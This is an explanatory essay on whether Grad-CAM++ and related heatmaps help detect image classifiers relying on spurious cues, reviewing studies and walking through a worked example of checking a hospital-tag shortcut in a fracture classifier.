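Something similar may have happened with the gliomas. These tumours grow into the surrounding tissue, which often swells, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that their network may have used this swelling, which lies outside the tumour mask. Meningiomas have sharp edges and occupy only slightly more cells, but most of the better methods had more than twice as much lift on them as on gliomas. The difference was smaller for Grad-CAM++, with a lift of 3.15 on meningiomas and 1.85 on gliomas. If the network relied on the swelling, the high lift of Grad-CAM++ on gliomas would count against its faithfulness.

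Poor localisation can also come from the network rather than the heatmap. In Chapagai and colleagues' test on Stanford X-rays, the heatmap's peak was in the right place for 54.1% of all outlined findings but for 68.7% of those the network had detected. Comparing two methods on the same network avoids this problem, because both explain the same classifier, but it doesn't show which heatmap is right. For the gliomas, researchers could cover the tumour and the swelling in turn and record how far the class score falls each time. If covering the swelling lowered the score more, a heatmap centred on the tumour would be less faithful to the network than one centred on the swelling, however well it matched the mask.

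## Whether Grad-CAM++ helps people notice a classifier using the wrong cues

Most people who use heatmaps have no outline of the correct evidence to compare them with, so they look at some pictures and judge whether the classifier seems to rely on sensible cues. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM++ heatmaps give people more trust in a network than Grad-CAM heatmaps do. Such trust is useful only if it falls when the network is faulty, which their experiment did not test because it included no faulty network.

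### Which heatmaps people preferred

Chattopadhyay and colleagues recruited 13 people who knew nothing about deep learning and showed them 250 ImageNet photographs, all the validation images from the five classes that VGG-16 recognised best. For each photograph, participants learned the class and saw a Grad-CAM and a Grad-CAM++ heatmap without knowing which was which. They picked the one they felt better described the object, or answered "same".

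Each photograph was worth one point, divided equally among 13 people's answers, so an option that 5 people chose received 0.38. Out of 250 points, Grad-CAM++ got 109.69, Grad-CAM got 56.08 and "same" got 84.23. About two thirds of the answers that expressed a preference favoured Grad-CAM++. The totals do not show whether all 13 people leaned the same way.

The result fits the finding that Grad-CAM++ tends to cover more of an object, since participants had to choose the heatmap that best described the object. It is little evidence of whether Grad-CAM++ helps people find faults, because the network was nearly always right about these classes. For the boat classifier that relied on water, the same question would have favoured a heatmap that outlined the boat over one that accurately highlighted the water. Domeniconi and colleagues warn that users may reject a heatmap that correctly highlights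 a shortcut because they expected to see something else.

One example in the original paper comes closer to finding a fault. An image-captioning network had mistaken coloured glasses for pillars. The Grad-CAM++ heatmap highlighted the glasses and a man, while Grad-CAM's did not highlight the man. This helps to explain the mistake, but the mistake was already visible in the caption.

### Networks with a planted cue

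A classifier that gives the right answers for the wrong reason is a harder problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test accuracy often fails to expose it, because the test images usually contain the same false cue as the training images. To test whether heatmaps do better, researchers plant a cue in the training images of one class and check whether the heatmaps reveal it.

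*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, includes a small example with code. The network distinguishes cats from cars in 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs, with 300 training images per class. One copy was trained on the original images, and another on images with a white 5×5-pixel square in the top left corner of every car photograph. Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside that square, for Grad-CAM and for a plain map of the gradient at each pixel.

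| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Peak in the corner, pixel gradients | Peak in the corner, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | original | 86.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Original | with marker | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cars with marker | original | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |
| Cars with marker | with marker | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |

Grad-CAM exposed the shortcut almost perfectly and gave no false alarms with the network that had never learned it. But this was an easy case because the network pools only once before its last convolution, so the heatmap has 16×16 cells and the marker is two and a half cells wide. On ResNet-50's 7×7 grid, a marker covering the same share of the image would be about one cell wide.

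The 92% figure is surprising because the original test images have nothing in that corner. A filter that detects the marker cannot brighten an area without one, so other filters must have been active there, perhaps ones that respond to the edge of the image. Birchfield counts the result in Grad-CAM's favour, since it reveals the shortcut even when the marker is absent. But someone who saw only one heatmap, bright over an empty corner, might dismiss it as noise.

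A heatmap can look reasonable even when the error comes from a cue that is missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a coloured patch in some training images, and the resulting network mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow. The Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted the sheep. Only a method that traces the answer back to influential training images pointed to the patch. This comparison covers only one picture.

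Neither of these experiments included Grad-CAM++. A marker that raises the score for "car" should have positive gradients, so Grad-CAM++ would probably highlight it too. Grad-CAM++ would be less suitable for finding a cue that counts against the chosen class, because it cannot subtract feature maps.

### A false cue with no location

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested Grad-CAM++ itself on a detector of AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEG files, and the detector had mostly learned to recognise the file format. Its area under the precision–recall curve was at first 0.9999 out of 1, but fell to 0.7254 when the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP.

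Compression leaves traces all over an image, so a heatmap has no particular place to highlight. Kuturin and colleagues found the fault by changing the files and running the detector again. They first tried to fix it by converting only the generated training images, but the detector then learned to recognise the conversion instead, and caught just 24.7% of generated images in their original format. Giving both classes the same final compression largely solved the problem.

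Heatmaps for the repaired detector were tested by blurring the regions they highlighted and recording how far the detector's score fell. Blurring the regions that Grad-CAM++ ranked highest lowered the score no more than blurring random ones, both for 200 photographs with an edited area and for 60 fully generated images. Twelve of the seventeen methods beat random regions on the edited photographs. The strongest methods covered parts of the image and measured the effect directly. Grad-CAM and LayerCAM also failed to beat random regions.

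The detector was a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and lacks the convolutional feature maps Grad-CAM++ was designed for, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary convolutional networks. It does show that applying Grad-CAM++ to a transformer can produce a plausible heatmap that has no measurable connection to the detector's answer.

Some cues do have a location but are invisible to people. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, though clinicians generally cannot. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, look for such cues by comparing three networks. If the network being examined diagnoses Alzheimer's disease, a second network learns the same task from data balanced by sex, and a third learns to predict sex.

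The program divides every heatmap into regions, ranks the regions by average brightness, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. If the first network's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is, the first network may be using sex as a shortcut. The method works with heatmaps from any technique. It requires training two extra networks and knowing which attribute to suspect, but no one has to recognise the cue by eye.

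### What people notice

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both heatmaps and people. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes, and required the network to reassign more than 85% of them to the cue's class.

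The heatmaps could confirm a visible cue if the researchers already knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blur. Some heatmaps also highlighted a cue that the network did not use. When the researchers looked only at images without the cue, they could not reliably use the heatmaps to tell a faulty network from a sound one.

In the second part, 200 people rated how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw heatmaps, while others saw different kinds of explanation or only the network's answers. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about false cues. Among people who had been warned, only a method that scores named concepts, such as "stripes", helped, and only when the cues were visible.

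This study is now dated, and it covered neither Grad-CAM nor Grad-CAM++. All its heatmaps came from methods that trace gradients back to the pixels, such as guided backpropagation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, compares the explanations of faulty and sound networks and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all.

Heatmaps can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied a classifier's answers on a few images and then had to predict its answers on new ones. One of the classifiers had learned a bias from pictures of huskies and wolves. People who saw uninformative explanations made worse predictions than people who saw none.

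Doctors tend to like heatmaps but do not necessarily diagnose better with them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the AI system's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a heatmap. Of the changes surgeons made to their decisions because of the explanation, 31% were for the worse. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

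None of these studies gave people Grad-CAM++ heatmaps of a network with a planted cue, and the preference study did not test whether the heatmaps help people find faults. So no experiment with people directly supports the claim that they do.

### What researchers conclude from the heatmaps

*MalariAI* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses Grad-CAM++ in a system for finding malaria parasites in photographs of blood. The system separates the blood cells, and EfficientNet-B0 then classifies each one as healthy or as infected with a parasite at a certain stage. This classifier is 98.36% accurate on correctly cropped cells. The system also produces a heatmap for each detected cell, which the researchers say lets microscopists verify the classification of individual parasites.

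In a numerical check of the heatmaps, the share of brightness inside the annotated box was 4.85 percentage points higher than chance would predict. This difference is very unlikely to be accidental, but it is small, and the box surrounds the whole blood cell rather than the parasite. A classifier that relied on the colour of the stain or the outline of the cell could pass the same test. Covering the parasite and classifying the cell again would better test what the microscopists are supposed to verify.

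Shadman, Murshed and Hussain (2025), in *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM*, examined a network that distinguishes live faces from printed photographs, masks and screens. They averaged heatmaps from Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++ and selected the brightest tenth. To test this selection, they reran the network on all 4,000 test images, keeping only the selected part of each. They repeated the test for each method separately and for random regions.

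| Part of the photograph kept | Average fall in confidence | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 28.75% | 35.33% |
| HiResCAM | 37.08% | 50.58% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 21.21% | 27.05% |
| Average of the three | 15.43% | 15.90% |
| Random regions | 26.42% | 26.90% |

Shadman and colleagues compare their combined method, but not the three existing methods, with random regions. Of those three, Grad-CAM++ did better than random regions on confidence and about the same on changed answers, while Grad-CAM and HiResCAM did worse on both. These results may partly reflect how the network responds to blacked-out images. If it tends to classify such images as fake, most of the 2,000 fake faces will keep their label whichever region remains visible. Separate results for live and fake faces would show whether this happens.

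The large difference between HiResCAM's poor result and Grad-CAM's also suggests that the program took the feature maps from before the last ReLU or from an earlier layer. The network, DenseNet-161, ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so the two methods should produce matching heatmaps from the final feature maps.

In the heatmap for one photograph of a live person, two of the three brightest regions were not on the face. The network could have been using a shortcut, such as the background of the live photographs, but the researchers did not follow this up. For a fake face that the network accepted as live, they made heatmaps for both classes. The "live" heatmap highlighted an eye, part of the forehead and one side of the body. They concluded that these features caused the mistake, but did not cover them to see whether the network's answer changed.

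Many studies judge heatmaps only by how they look. *Global–local feature fusion*, a 2026 study of brain tumours, infers from Grad-CAM++ heatmaps that the network bases its decisions on structures relevant to the disease. The published figure shows one image per class from each of two collections. In *Explainable ensemble deep learning with semantic searching for skin disease classification*, the researchers acknowledge that they judged the heatmaps by eye because the image collection has no lesion outlines. They also take the network's high confidence as a sign that it used the lesion, but a network that relies on a shortcut can be just as confident.

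### How to check a heatmap

The following procedure treats a heatmap as a suggestion about where to look and then tests the suggestion on the classifier.

1. **Choose a layer whose cells are smaller than the suspected cue.** A tag 20 pixels wide is narrower than one of ResNet-50's 32-pixel cells, so its brightness can spread well beyond it or disappear. An earlier layer has smaller cells but noisier heatmaps, so it is worth looking at both.

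2. **Make a heatmap for the rival class too.** If the same place is bright for both classes, it does not explain why the network chose one of them. Eshghi and colleagues describe Finer-CAM, a method that explains why one class scores higher than a similar one. A program can apply the same idea by starting the backward pass from the difference between the two class scores. For mistakes, the class that the network wrongly chose is the most informative. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (2024) uses Grad-CAM++ in this way, but assumes without further testing that whatever it highlights is a false cue.

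3. **Compare the heatmap with HiResCAM from the same layer.** If a region is bright only with Grad-CAM++, the brightness may come from sharing one weight across a whole feature map or from discarding negative gradients. Adding plain Grad-CAM helps to separate the two causes.

4. **Cover the highlighted region and run the classifier again.** This is the most important step, because it tests the classifier directly. A covered region of the same size elsewhere serves as a control. At least two kinds of filling are advisable: in one of Kuturin and colleagues' tests, replacing blur with an average colour turned the advantage of a group of methods into a disadvantage. The class score should be recorded along with the probability, which can barely move when the network is very confident.

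5. **Replace the weights of the classifier head with random numbers.** A heatmap that stays almost the same mainly shows where the image contains patterns, whatever the classes are.

6. **Look at many images, including correct answers and mistakes.** *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a heatmap may not reveal a shortcut in every image, even if the network always uses it. Its method divides images into labelled segments and lists the average brightness of each, which exposed shortcuts that had little effect on accuracy. Another option is to group similar heatmaps automatically, so that an unusual group, such as those with a bright corner, stands out.

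The images for step 6 should not be hand-picked. *Training-Label Efficiency in Vision-Based Inspection of LNG Tank Cables*, a 2026 study of cable damage, shows up to three examples each of detected defects, missed defects, false alarms and correctly passed cables. All the Grad-CAM heatmaps are for the "defect" class, so readers can compare them. A dozen pictures may still not reveal a rare shortcut, and the study presents them only as a rough check.

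### A tag in the corner

Text in the corner of a medical image is a plausible wrong cue. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* reports that DeGrave and colleagues found COVID-19 detectors that relied on text markers and the borders of X-rays. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a ResNet-50 looks for fractures, and many of the fracture images come from one hospital, which prints a 40×24-pixel tag in the top left corner.

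The network is right for 343 of 400 test images, or 86%. Splitting the results by tag gives the first warning:

| Image | Correct with tag | Correct without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 118 of 120 | 48 of 80 |
| No fracture | 6 of 20 | 171 of 180 |

This pattern could also arise if fractures were more obvious and healthy bones more confusing at the tagged hospital, so the tag itself needs testing. The tag is little more than one cell wide and less than one cell high in the last layer, so the investigator also uses an earlier layer with 14×14 cells, where the tag measures two and a half cells by one and a half.

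The Grad-CAM++ heatmap for "fracture" peaks in the corner for 96 of the 120 tagged fractures, but for only 5 of the 80 untagged ones. The heatmap for "no fracture" rarely peaks there. The HiResCAM heatmap, computed from the same layer, peaks in the corner for 90 of the 120 tagged fractures. With a random classifier head, the Grad-CAM++ count drops from 96 to 11, so the brightness there depends on what the network learned about the classes, not just on the tag's sharp edges.

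Next, the investigator covers the tag with a copy of the nearby background. In a typical tagged fracture image, the score for "fracture" falls from 3.1 to 0.9, while the score for "no fracture" stays at 1.0. The probability of a fracture falls from 0.89 to 0.48, and the classifier's answer changes to "no fracture". Covering a patch of the same size in another corner lowers the "fracture" score only to 3.0.

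The reverse test is to paste the tag onto the 171 untagged images of healthy bones that the network classified correctly. If the network now classifies 120 of them as fractures, the tag alone changes its answer 70% of the time, which is strong evidence of a shortcut. The network must also have learned something about bones, because it correctly identified 48 untagged fractures.

The investigator can remove the tags and retrain the network, but has to edit the images of both classes in the same way. Black boxes over the tags would appear mostly on fracture images, and the network could learn to use the boxes. Kuturin and colleagues' first attempt at a repair failed in a similar way. The hospital's scanner may also leave traces elsewhere in the image, so the new network needs the same checks as the old one.

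### What a heatmap cannot show

A Grad-CAM++ heatmap shows where a pattern occurred but not the pattern itself, so a bright corner does not show which property of the tag matters. The network might respond to the letters, the white rectangle, its sharp edges or its position. An investigator can find out by changing one property at a time, for example by replacing the letters with a blank rectangle or moving the tag to another corner. By contrast, the network in *Attri-Net* (2024) was built to display the typical evidence for each class as an image. When researchers planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in X-rays of enlarged hearts, the text was legible in that image.

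A heatmap also does not show how two regions work together. Here are the "fracture" scores of three imaginary networks, depending on what is visible:

| How the network uses the evidence | Neither | Tag only | Fracture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | −2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It needs both | −2 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| It adds them up | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

For an image with a tag and a fracture, all three networks give the same score, and their heatmaps could highlight both places equally. Covering the tag lowers the score by 0, 5 and 2.5. In the first network, covering the tag alone would wrongly suggest that it does not matter, which is why the investigator should also paste it onto other images. The interaction between the two regions is

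I = S(both) − S(tag only) − S(fracture only) + S(neither)

For the three networks, I is −5, 5 and 0. Measuring it takes four runs of the classifier, with each region covered and uncovered.

A heatmap also doesn't show how sure the network is. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average score of the explanations they tried. One complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident". Finally, someone can deliberately train a network so that its heatmaps mislead people who inspect it.
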